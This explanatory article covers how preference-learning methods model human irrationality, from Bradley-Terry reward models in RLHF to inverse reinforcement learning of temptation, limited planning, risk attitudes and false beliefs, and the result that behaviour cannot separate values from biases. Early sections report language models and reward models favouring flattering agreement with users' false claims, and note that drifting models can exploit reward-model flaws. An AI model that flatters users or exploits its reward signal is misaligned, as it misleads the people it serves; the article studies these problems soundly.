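# Models of Human Irrationality in Preference Learning, and Why Language-Model Training Dropped Them

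## How a preference model turns choices into values

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system works out what people want from what they do, choose or approve of. Researchers turned to it because many goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, where it is not clear what function of the robot's sensor readings would reward a good result. One of the field's two main forms, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behaviour. The other, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a system to score well on a reward model, a learned function that gives each output a score meant to reflect its value to people. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT.

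Both forms need an assumption about how people err. People choose badly when they are tired or in a hurry, and a system that treated every choice as what the person wanted would learn their mistakes along with their wishes. The rater model is the assumed rule that links what a person values to what they choose. A rater is anyone who judges or compares a system's outputs.

### A flattering answer and an accurate one

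Suppose a user tells a chatbot something false and asks for a comment. One reply explains why the user is wrong. The other agrees and argues well for the false claim. A rater reads both and picks the second.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) set up this comparison with 266 misconceptions in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. To make the agreeing replies as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowd-workers then judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model Anthropic used to train its Claude 2 assistant scored the agreeing reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

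This looks like a mistake. The raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no pride to protect, and the most likely explanation is that some of them believed a falsehood because it was well written. Other cases are less clear. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. These participants were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. If they wanted a sympathetic listener, their choice was not a mistake.

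In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that participants rated an assistant as less respectful and less satisfying when it had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Yet when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the model got 81.9% of questions right with those instructions and 59.6% without them. Instructions to flatter more did not raise the ratings any further. The participants may value courtesy, or they may have mistaken correction for rudeness.

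People sometimes have good reason to prefer an answer that agrees with them. Across the three collections of human comparisons that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A learning system therefore needs some way to tell whether a vote for agreement reflects a value or a mistake, and subtracting a fixed amount for flattery cannot do that.

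### Reward and planner

The evidence is mostly demonstrations and comparisons. In a demonstration, a person performs the task, for instance by steering a robot arm or writing a model answer. In a comparison, a person looks at two outputs and says which is better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both, along with many other kinds of feedback, as choices from a set of options. A rater who compares two video clips sees the whole set, but a demonstrator chooses implicitly from everything he or she could have done, so the researcher has to guess what that set contained.

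Comparisons require less of people than demonstrations do. Christiano and colleagues used them to train behaviour that people can recognise but not easily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Their contractors typically needed three to five seconds per judgement.

Whatever kind of evidence a system gets, the behaviour in it has two hidden causes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) separates them into a reward and a planner. The reward, R, is how much the person values each outcome. The planner, p, turns a reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. In the paper's notation, p(R) = π, where the policy, π, is a full description of what the person does in each situation.

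The split between reward and planner matters because different combinations can explain the same choice. A rater who picks the flattering answer may have a reward for accuracy and a planner that fluent writing can fool, or a reward for agreement and a planner that works perfectly. Both explanations predict the same click, but the chatbot should behave in opposite ways depending on which is correct.

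### From values to choice probabilities

To get from a choice back to a value, a researcher has to assume something about the planner. The most common assumption is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For an option c from a set C:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

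Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and β is the rationality parameter, which sets how closely choices follow differences in reward. The model is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who worked on statistical mechanics.

The exponential in the Boltzmann formula can be derived in two ways. Stanford's lecture slides *Reward Models* start from the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom that people choose each option with probability proportional to some positive weight. Setting that weight equal to the exponential of the reward gives the formula. Jeon and colleagues start from a person whose choices, on average, come within a fixed margin of the best available reward. The probability distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond that is also the Boltzmann formula, with a wider margin giving a smaller β.

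With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β r(A)) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Its original purpose was closer to ranking sports teams, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. In preference learning, the outputs are the players and the rater's choice is the result of the match.

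The table gives the probability that a rater picks A for different values of β and different gaps in value.

| Value gap, r(A) − r(B) | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 55% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0, the rater picks either option with equal probability. When the options differ in value by 1, a rater at β = 1 picks the worse one about 27 times in 100, and a rater at β = 5 picks it less than once in 100.

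The figure of 73% appears twice because only the product of β and the gap affects the probability. Comparisons alone therefore cannot distinguish a careful rater who sees small differences from a careless rater who sees large ones. Many researchers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) points out. Omitting β does little harm if the scale of the rewards can adjust. If the scale is fixed, too high a β makes the system overconfident, because it treats each mistake as strong evidence about what the person wants.

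Researchers use the formula in reverse, to estimate values from choices. If 731 of 1,000 raters prefer A, and β is 1, the estimated gap in value is the natural logarithm of 731/269, or about 1.

### Noise, lapses and systematic bias

The Boltzmann-rational model accounts for one kind of error, random noise that favours neither option. For example, a rater comparing two summaries of similar quality might pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Over many judgements these errors average out, and the rater picks the better summary more often.

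Real raters often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the people who labelled its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If noise caused all the disagreement, and the gap in value between the two answers were the same in every pair, each rater would pick the better answer about 84% of the time.

A lapse is a judgement that has nothing to do with the options, as when a rater clicks without reading. Noise becomes rarer as the gap in value grows, but lapses do not. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random:

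P(A over B) = 0.9 × (the Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05.

This probability never rises above 95%, however much better A is. Without the adjustment, the model would assign almost no probability to a careless click against an obviously better option, and the fitted rewards would shift to account for even one such click.

Systematic bias consistently favours one kind of option, such as longer answers or answers with a confident tone. Suppose an accurate answer is worth 1 more than a flattering one, β is 1, and raters' bias towards flattery adds 2 to the flattering answer on the same scale. The net difference is then 1 − 2 = −1, so raters pick the accurate answer only 27% of the time. A reward fitted to their votes would rank the flattering answer first, no matter how many votes were collected.

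Such a bias can be hard to see in the data. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that a steady preference for familiar formats or concise answers can fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a good fit does not rule out bias. Checking whether raters agree does not help much either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias, in which case they will agree on the wrong answer.

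Some evidence suggests that errors of this kind are common. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. That does not show which verdict was right, but we would not expect pure noise to lean one way.

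If a researcher treats raters' errors as random noise when they are in fact biased, the rater model is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't match how people judge. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it well known that the standard models of behaviour in IRL are misspecified in most applications. More data does not fix this, because it only makes the estimate more precise under the wrong model.

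Identifiability, a separate issue, is whether unlimited data would single out one reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it often would not. This is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same decisions. Adding 10 to every score, for instance, changes no comparison. Xing describes a less harmless case, in which an even split of votes may mean that two answers are equally good or that one has a serious flaw few raters notice.

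### The RLHF pipeline

Language-model developers built RLHF around the two-option formula. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) already had the main parts, and the version that Ouyang and colleagues used for OpenAI's InstructGPT became the template. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs. Next, the team fitted a reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which fits the Bradley-Terry model with β set to 1. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to maximise the language model's average score minus a penalty, τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities, π, have moved from those of its starting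 point, π_ref, and the KL coefficient τ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty limits this movement because a model that drifts too far can exploit flaws in the reward model. (Many papers write β for τ, but that β is unrelated to the rationality of raters.) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how RLHF is now just one part of what developers do after a model's initial training, alongside methods such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

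This standard recipe does not model raters who fall for flattery or misread an answer. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) had built explicit models of people who plan badly or hold false beliefs, yet Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course, calls IRL "oddly absent from RLHF practice". It is unclear how much this omission matters. According to the Stanford slides, results are "very poor" when a system treats an irrational person as only noisy, but Ghosal and colleagues found that a noise-only model with a well-chosen β can handle many systematic biases.

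## 2000 to 2018: inverse reinforcement learning begins to model biased people

Early IRL assumed that demonstrators made no mistakes. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell looked for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be the best possible. This works poorly for people, because a single mistake can rule out the true reward. If a woman who only wants coffee takes a wrong turn on the way to the coffee shop, her behaviour no longer fits the hypothesis that she only wants coffee.

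By 2008, two versions of IRL had relaxed the assumption. Bayesian IRL (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives each candidate reward a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. Maximum-entropy IRL (Ziebart and colleagues, 2008) assumes as little as possible about the demonstrator beyond what the demonstrations show. Both model a person who is optimal apart from noise and follows roughly the Boltzmann formula throughout a task. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses a later variant that replaces the reward with Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s, including everything the person expects to follow from it. In these models, a wrong turn makes the coffee hypothesis less likely but does not eliminate it.

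Noise still cannot explain someone who smokes every day and wishes he didn't. Under a noise-only model, either he wants to smoke or he acts almost at random. Neither seems right, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues argue in their online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*. The smoker's behaviour is easy to predict, and a big mistake in one part of his life does not mean he behaves randomly in the rest.

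### Temptation and hyperbolic discounting

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model of people who give in to temptation or hold false beliefs. They started with a Boltzmann-rational agent that compares actions by their expected utility, EU:

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + the average of EU(s′, a′).

U(s, a) is the immediate utility of the action, s′ is the situation it leads to, and a′ is the action the agent expects to take next.

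They added hyperbolic discounting to this. It is a standard model of impatience in psychology and economics, in which a reward that arrives after a delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = $55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. If both payments come 30 days later, the $100 is worth 100/31, or about $3.23, today and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about $3.44. The person therefore plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

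Exponential discounting, in which each extra day of delay cuts the value by the same percentage, never produces such a reversal. A person who reverses has, in a sense, expressed two preferences, so a preference-learning system has to select which one to satisfy. Evans and colleagues choose the undiscounted utilities.

With discounting, the formula for expected utility becomes

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1).

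The agent's next action depends on whether it foresees its own impatience. A naive agent assumes that its future self will weigh rewards as it does now, so it predicts a′ using the delay d + 1. A sophisticated agent knows that its future self will treat the next reward as immediate, so it predicts a′ using a delay of zero. Both agents use a delay of zero when they actually choose a′, so only the sophisticated agent predicts its choice with the correct delay.

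### The walk to the vegetarian cafe

The test environment was a small gridworld, a map of squares on which an agent walks to a place to eat. It had a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. One donut branch was slightly closer to the starting point, and the other was on the shortest route to the cafe.

Alice, a naive agent, sets off for the cafe by the shortest route but passes a donut store on the way and eats there. An unbiased agent would have gone to the store's nearer branch if she wanted donuts, or kept walking if she wanted the cafe. Beth, a sophisticated agent with similar tastes, takes a longer route that avoids the donut store and reaches the cafe.

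As an invented example, suppose donuts are worth 10, the cafe is worth 19, k is 1 and the delay is in minutes. The nearer donut branch is 4 minutes away, the branch on the route is 5 minutes away and the cafe is 7 minutes away. At the start, the cafe is worth 19/8 ≈ 2.4 to Alice and the nearer donuts are worth 10/5 = 2, so she heads for the cafe. Four minutes later, she is 1 minute from the second donut branch and 3 minutes from the cafe. The donuts are now worth 10/2 = 5 and the cafe is worth 19/4 = 4.75, so she stops for donuts. Beth foresees that she would do the same on this route, so she takes the detour. If it takes 8 minutes, the cafe is still worth 19/9 ≈ 2.1 to her at the start, more than either donut branch.

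With the other numbers held fixed, a single walk can narrow down how much Alice values the cafe. She sets out for the cafe only if it is worth more than 16, and gives in to the donuts only if the cafe is worth less than 20. So if she is naive, a system can conclude that she likes the cafe more than the donuts, but not overwhelmingly. Evans and colleagues' model similarly inferred that Alice was either naive or extremely noisy, and that if she was naive, the cafe had to be worth somewhat more to her than the donuts.

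### Inferring values, beliefs and biases together

The system does not know in advance that Alice is naive. It considers many possible people, each with their own utilities, beliefs, discount rate k, noise level β and type. The type says whether the person discounts the future and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated. For each candidate θ, the program works out how that person would plan and how likely they would be to take the observed walk. It then applies Bayes' rule:

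P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

The model represents beliefs as probabilities, which the agent updates as it sees more of the map. This allows a different explanation of Beth's detour. Suppose the longer route passes the noodle shop, which is closed. Beth may have wanted noodles and settled for the cafe when she found the shop closed. Under the model, this explanation is most plausible if Beth was confident that the shop was open and liked noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence of how much she likes noodles.

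This joint inference can contradict a count of choices. In another example, the same agent goes out three times, eats at the donut store twice and takes the long route to the vegetarian cafe once. A Bradley-Terry fit to the tally alone would put the donut store ahead by ln 2, or about 0.7. Evans and colleagues' model instead gave a probability of 0.59, plus or minus 0.05, that the agent preferred the cafe, because the detour looks like an effort to avoid temptation. The probability rose when they lowered the prior on high noise. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the trip to the cafe only as noise.

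A probability of 0.59 is only slightly above chance, and it depends on what the researchers assumed about noise before seeing any data. Still, a system that allowed only for noise would have become more confident in the wrong answer each time the person chose a donut.

### Comparing the model with human judges

Alice and Beth are fictional, so nobody can check what they want. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model with human judgement, reasoning that people are good at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. Cognitive scientists such as Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum had already used much the same mathematics to describe how people work out one another's goals.

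In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had already seen her go to the vegetarian cafe twice. They rated several explanations from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. They gave lower ratings to wanting variety or a long walk.

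The second experiment removed these hints and asked 31 people to explain Alice's walk in their own words and 40 to explain Beth's. They now mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than time inconsistency. One wrote that the agent "did not know there was a closer location", and another that he might simply prefer the second donut shop. The three explanations the model rated most plausible were also the participants' top three. Temptation was less plausible partly because it produces Alice's walk only if the cafe's value falls within the narrow range in the example above, whereas not knowing about a shop is enough on its own.

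In the third experiment, 50 people judged from three outings which restaurant the agent preferred, and 54% (about 27 people) chose the cafe. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority in line with the model, but their margin of 7 percentage points includes an even split, and the usual formula for 50 independent answers gives a 95% margin of about 14. The first two experiments are better evidence that people explain behaviour through temptation and false beliefs. The third mainly shows that people do not just count choices, since counting would have favoured donuts.

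### People who plan only so far ahead

*Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (Evans and Goodman, 2015) applies the approach used for hyperbolic discounting to people who cannot think through every consequence. Evans and Goodman presented the paper at a 2015 workshop on bounded optimality at the machine learning conference NIPS. The workshop brought computer scientists together with psychologists and neuroscientists who study how people make decisions with limited time and memory.

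In one of the paper's examples, a hiker named John chooses between a spectacular tall peak and a safer short one. The tall peak carries a small risk of death or injury. John knows the risk, but he plans by imagining the climb a limited number of times and averaging the results. If the risk is 1% and he imagines ten climbs, there is about a 90% chance that none ends in disaster, in which case he ignores the danger completely.

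Suppose a system observes John climbing the tall peak and assumes that he planned perfectly. It must infer that the better view is worth more to him than 1% of the harm from a disaster. The worse the disaster, the higher its estimate of how much he values the view, even though the severity makes no difference to a hiker who never imagined the accident. This is one example of how errors from assuming optimality "can get arbitrarily bad", as Kumar (2016) writes in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project summary for the Future of Life Institute.

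Procrastination leads to similar errors. A naive discounter puts off a task every day because he expects to do it tomorrow. In the textbook's example, a system watches someone put off a task that is due in ten days. With two days left, a model that assumes optimal planning infers that he doesn't care about the task, and gives a probability of 0.005 that he will do it at the last minute. A model that allows for discounting gives a probability of about 0.2. If he then does the work on the last day, the first model infers that he cares a lot and is also extremely erratic. The second model's estimate of how much he cares also rises, but its estimate of how erratic he is barely changes.

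Evans and Goodman also modelled two forms of myopia. In the simpler form, a person ignores all rewards and penalties beyond a certain point. In the other, the person ignores the benefit of anything they would learn beyond that point. Both can make people stick with what they know. For example, someone may keep choosing chocolate over an unknown option that could turn out to be champagne. An optimal planner has little reason to explore with only two choices left, but one who still refuses to try the unknown option with ten left must like chocolate very much. If the model allows for myopia, the person may instead not be looking that far ahead.

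These results come from simulated people, so they show what would go wrong if people planned in these ways, not how often they do. It can also be hard to tell one limitation from another. *Myopia and Discounting* describes perfectly patient people who imagine the future with random error and, knowing this, adjust their estimates towards their prior expectations. If the error grows in proportion to the delay, they behave as though they discount the future by 1/(1 + αt), where t is the delay and α is a constant, which is the same hyperbolic curve. A clearer picture of the future might change their choices, but it would not necessarily help someone who is tempted by immediate rewards.

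Research on limited planning continued after 2018. For example, *Modeling boundedly rational agents with latent inference budgets* jointly estimates a person's goals and how long they plan.

### Attitudes to risk

Most IRL methods assume that people care only about the average outcome, so a 10% chance of losing $1,000 is as bad as losing $100 for certain. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) replaced this average with a risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. An extended version, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017), used conditional value at risk as its main example. This measure is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α = 1, it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks, the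 person considers only the worst cases.

Suppose a driver can either follow the car in front closely, with a 10% chance of a crash that means a loss of 20 and no loss otherwise, or hang back and take a sure loss of 3. Following closely has an average loss of 2, so a risk-neutral driver does it. A driver who considers only the worst 20% of outcomes hangs back, because half of those outcomes are crashes and their average loss is 10. A system that assumes this driver is risk neutral will infer that a crash means a loss of at least 30, when the true figure is 20.

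The worst-20% driver behaves as though the chance of a crash were 50%. Singh and colleagues use a family of risk measures, called coherent risk measures, each of which is likewise equivalent to taking a set of possible probabilities and planning for the worst of them. Their method therefore learns a person's attitude to risk by estimating this set from the person's choices. The extended version can estimate the person's costs at the same time.

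The set of probabilities is useful because some choices do not fit any assignment of values to outcomes. In the Ellsberg paradox, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red pays $10, and also when black does. If a person has one fixed estimate of the second urn's mix, no values for winning and losing can explain both choices. A person who plans for the worst plausible mix would choose the first urn both times.

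The researchers tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator. Each participant had to follow an erratic lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. With about a minute of training data per person, the method reproduced driving styles ranging from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. It predicted behaviour better than a risk-neutral model, especially when a collision was possible. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) took a similar approach, using a value function based on prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities.

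Predicting a driver's behavior more accurately does not tell us whether their caution comes from the reward or the planner. A self-driving car should keep its distance for someone who dislikes danger, but someone who overestimates the chance of a crash may be glad to learn that it can safely move closer.

### Wrong beliefs about how the world responds

A person can plan well and still fail because they misunderstand the controls. Reddy and colleagues model people with false beliefs about dynamics, the rules that determine what happens after each action. For instance, someone who underestimates inertia will brake too late, even though their timing would be right if inertia were as low as they believe.

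The method first has the person perform tasks whose rewards the researchers already know, such as steering to a marked target. The algorithm looks for imagined dynamics under which the person's actions would have been close to optimal. It adjusts the values Q and the imagined dynamics together to make the observed actions as likely as possible under the Boltzmann formula. It also penalises any Q that is inconsistent with the known reward and the imagined dynamics. The researchers then hold the imagined dynamics fixed and infer what the person is trying to do on a new task.

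One practice task is not enough, because if every demonstration has the same target, the algorithm can fit any action with a model in which the person expects that action to lead straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues avoided this by using several targets. They also tried restricting the imagined dynamics to outcomes that some action could produce.

In one simulation, a user moved around a seven-by-seven grid with the direction buttons mixed up. Standard IRL could not recover the user's reward because it treated the wrong moves as deliberate. It recovered the reward accurately when given the dynamics that the new method had learned. An alternative that estimated the rewards and the false beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, so the tasks with known rewards seem to matter a great deal.

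Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players tended to act as though gravity were weaker than it was, and crashed often. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. It used that slower game to estimate where each player was trying to go, then chose the thruster that would get them there in the real one. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

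This result is encouraging but indirect. The game's goal was obvious, so the study did not test whether the method could discover what a real person wanted. The only evidence that it can comes from the simulated user. The assistance also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might help any beginner, whatever they believed about gravity.

### What the methods needed

All of these methods worked in small formal environments, where a researcher could write down the possible situations, the available actions and what each action does. The program needs this description to simulate how a biased person would plan. Evans and colleagues used a map with a few restaurants. Reddy and colleagues used a more complicated game, but in their continuous tasks they described the player's imagined physics with at most seven parameters. They said that going beyond that would need better ways to rule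 out false explanations.

The method also required a lot of computation. Evans and colleagues divided each unknown quantity into a grid of values and checked every combination. Ten possible values for each of six unknowns (three restaurant utilities, a discount rate, a noise level and a belief about opening hours) give a million combinations, and the program has to work out a plan for each one. Planning itself takes a lot of computation when the person is uncertain about the world, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the length of the task. Singh and colleagues reduced the computation by assuming that drivers look only a short way ahead.

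The researcher also had to name the bias in advance. Evans and colleagues' program could discover that Alice was naive only because "naive" was on its list of types. If someone takes the long route to the cafe because they enjoy the walk, and the program has no term for enjoying walks, it has to attribute the detour to willpower, a false belief or noise. Singh and colleagues' family of risk measures is broader than a single bias, but it still covers only attitudes to uncertain costs. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues asked whether a system could learn the bias from data instead. However, Armstrong and Mindermann had already proved that behaviour cannot separate a person's biases from their values without further assumptions.

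## 2015 to 2019: whether human errors can be inferred from behaviour

Two years before that proof, Paul Christiano argued informally for a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He asked how such a system could work out even roughly what the person wants, and considered the problem wide open.

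### Imitating people and improving on them

Christiano liked the idea of inferring goals from behaviour, partly because researchers could start building and testing such systems right away. He was worried about systems that have to do better than the people they learn from. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers normally call a model of a person better if it predicts the person more accurately. A perfect model would take a system as far as imitation "and no farther", because the system would repeat the person's mistakes.
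2. Many important uses of AI need better decisions than the available human experts can make.
3. To make better decisions, a system has to know which parts of people's behaviour are mistakes, so that it can drop them and keep the rest.
4. Predictive accuracy cannot provide this knowledge, because a model can predict a mistake perfectly and still treat it as what the person wanted.
5. Someone therefore has to supply a model of human error, which is probably no easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

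Christiano called the error model "the main affair" because predicting people's choices is not enough to identify their mistakes. For example, a chatbot could perfectly predict when a rater will pick a flattering answer over an accurate one, but it would still need an error model to conclude that the pick was a mistake.

Christiano's claim that modelling people's errors is as hard as modelling the whole person is the one most open to doubt. He argued that human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes shaped by evolution. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thought it was probably something like reproductive success, which is not the answer we are looking for. This is a judgement rather than a proof, and a system can often improve on someone without a full model of their errors. For example, if a driver's steering wobbles at random, a model that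 treats all errors as random noise will treat the wobble as error, and the car will drive more smoothly than the driver did.

Christiano accepted that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people can behave more or less rationally. He did not expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

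Armstrong and Mindermann formalised this worry. They assumed that the system already has the person's exact policy π, so observing the person for longer would add no information. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. They proved that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives, so p(R) = π for every R.

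This planner describes someone whose wants have no effect on what they do, which is hard to believe of anyone. But the behaviour alone cannot rule it out, and it is not the only strange planner that fits. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define an opposite planner, −p, which treats each reward as if its sign were reversed:

−p(R) = p(−R).

If we give the opposite planner the opposite reward, the two minus signs cancel:

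−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If p is a rational planner that always chooses the option with the highest reward, −p is an anti-rational planner that always chooses the one with the lowest. A person who chooses the worst option according to −R behaves exactly like a person who chooses the best option according to R.

The table applies this to the rater. All four descriptions predict that the rater will pick the flattering answer.

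| How the rater chooses | Value of the flattering answer | Value of the accurate answer | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the answer with the highest value | 1 | 0 | Flatter |
| Picks the answer with the lowest value | −1 | 0 | Be accurate |
| Picks the flattering answer whatever its value | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Wants accuracy, but fluent writing fools them | 0 | 1 | Be accurate |

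This problem is worse than the usual lack of identifiability in IRL, which is often harmless or can be reduced by observing an optimal person in new environments. Here, a reward and its exact opposite can both fit the person's behaviour, however many environments the system sees.

A system cannot fully protect itself by choosing a policy that is tolerable under every reward, either. A policy's regret is the gap between the best possible result under a reward and the result the policy gets. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Suppose a system must press one of two buttons, each worth between −1 and 1. If it presses the left button, its regret could be as high as 2. If it tosses a coin, its average regret could still be 1, and no other policy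 has a lower worst-case regret.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would rule out the rater who always picks the lowest value. They measured simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

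Running a compatible planner on its reward produces π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. The strange pairs come very close to this limit. A program for the planner that ignores its reward only has to contain π and an instruction to follow it. Another strange pair combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else. This describes a perfectly rational person whose only desire is to behave exactly as they do.

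Simplicity also cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a short program describes the correct planner and reward, adding two minus signs gives an almost equally short program for the opposite planner and reward. Which program is shorter may depend on the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the strange ones. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A correct account of the buyers would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational, and people disagree about that. When psychologists asked people which choice was rational in a well-known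 puzzle about gambles, participants gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

This part of the argument is weaker, because a detailed explanation can still be the shortest way to generate the facts. The laws of physics, for example, imply a great deal about events that never happened, yet they may be the most compact description of the events that did. If human behaviour comes from something like a planner and a reward, the correct pair might be among the simplest, though the problem with the minus signs would remain.

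### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a system needs normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want, or what counts as a mistake, that nobody could derive from observation alone. They compared this to David Hume's argument that we cannot conclude what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some such assumptions.

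In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and will win unless Bob holds the last two tens, which is unlikely. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. Either way, her call is rational given her beliefs, but the rewards in the two cases are exact opposites.

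If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to read her code and see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. With a human brain, researchers would first have to find out which signals represent the estimated chance of winning, so they would still need assumptions even if they had access to the brain.

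The obvious reply to the theorem is that a few common-sense assumptions would be enough to rule out the wrong rewards. In the comments on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a reader argued that picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself was enough to reject the idea that he does the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong agreed that any particular strange reward is easy to reject, but said that a vast number of others would remain, many of them simpler than the correct one. He thought that someone who kept adding examples until only the correct reward was left would have specified that reward by hand. The reader replied that even a few tests would remove a large share of the harmful candidates. They did not settle the question, and the theorem doesn't either, because it applies only when no such assumptions are made.

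*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes two ways this could turn out. In the optimistic case, people label a few examples, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias", and the system learns from them what a preference is. It can then use psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. Without the labels, this text is just more behaviour. A system could explain a psychology paper as something its author wanted to write, without treating the paper as information about human bias.

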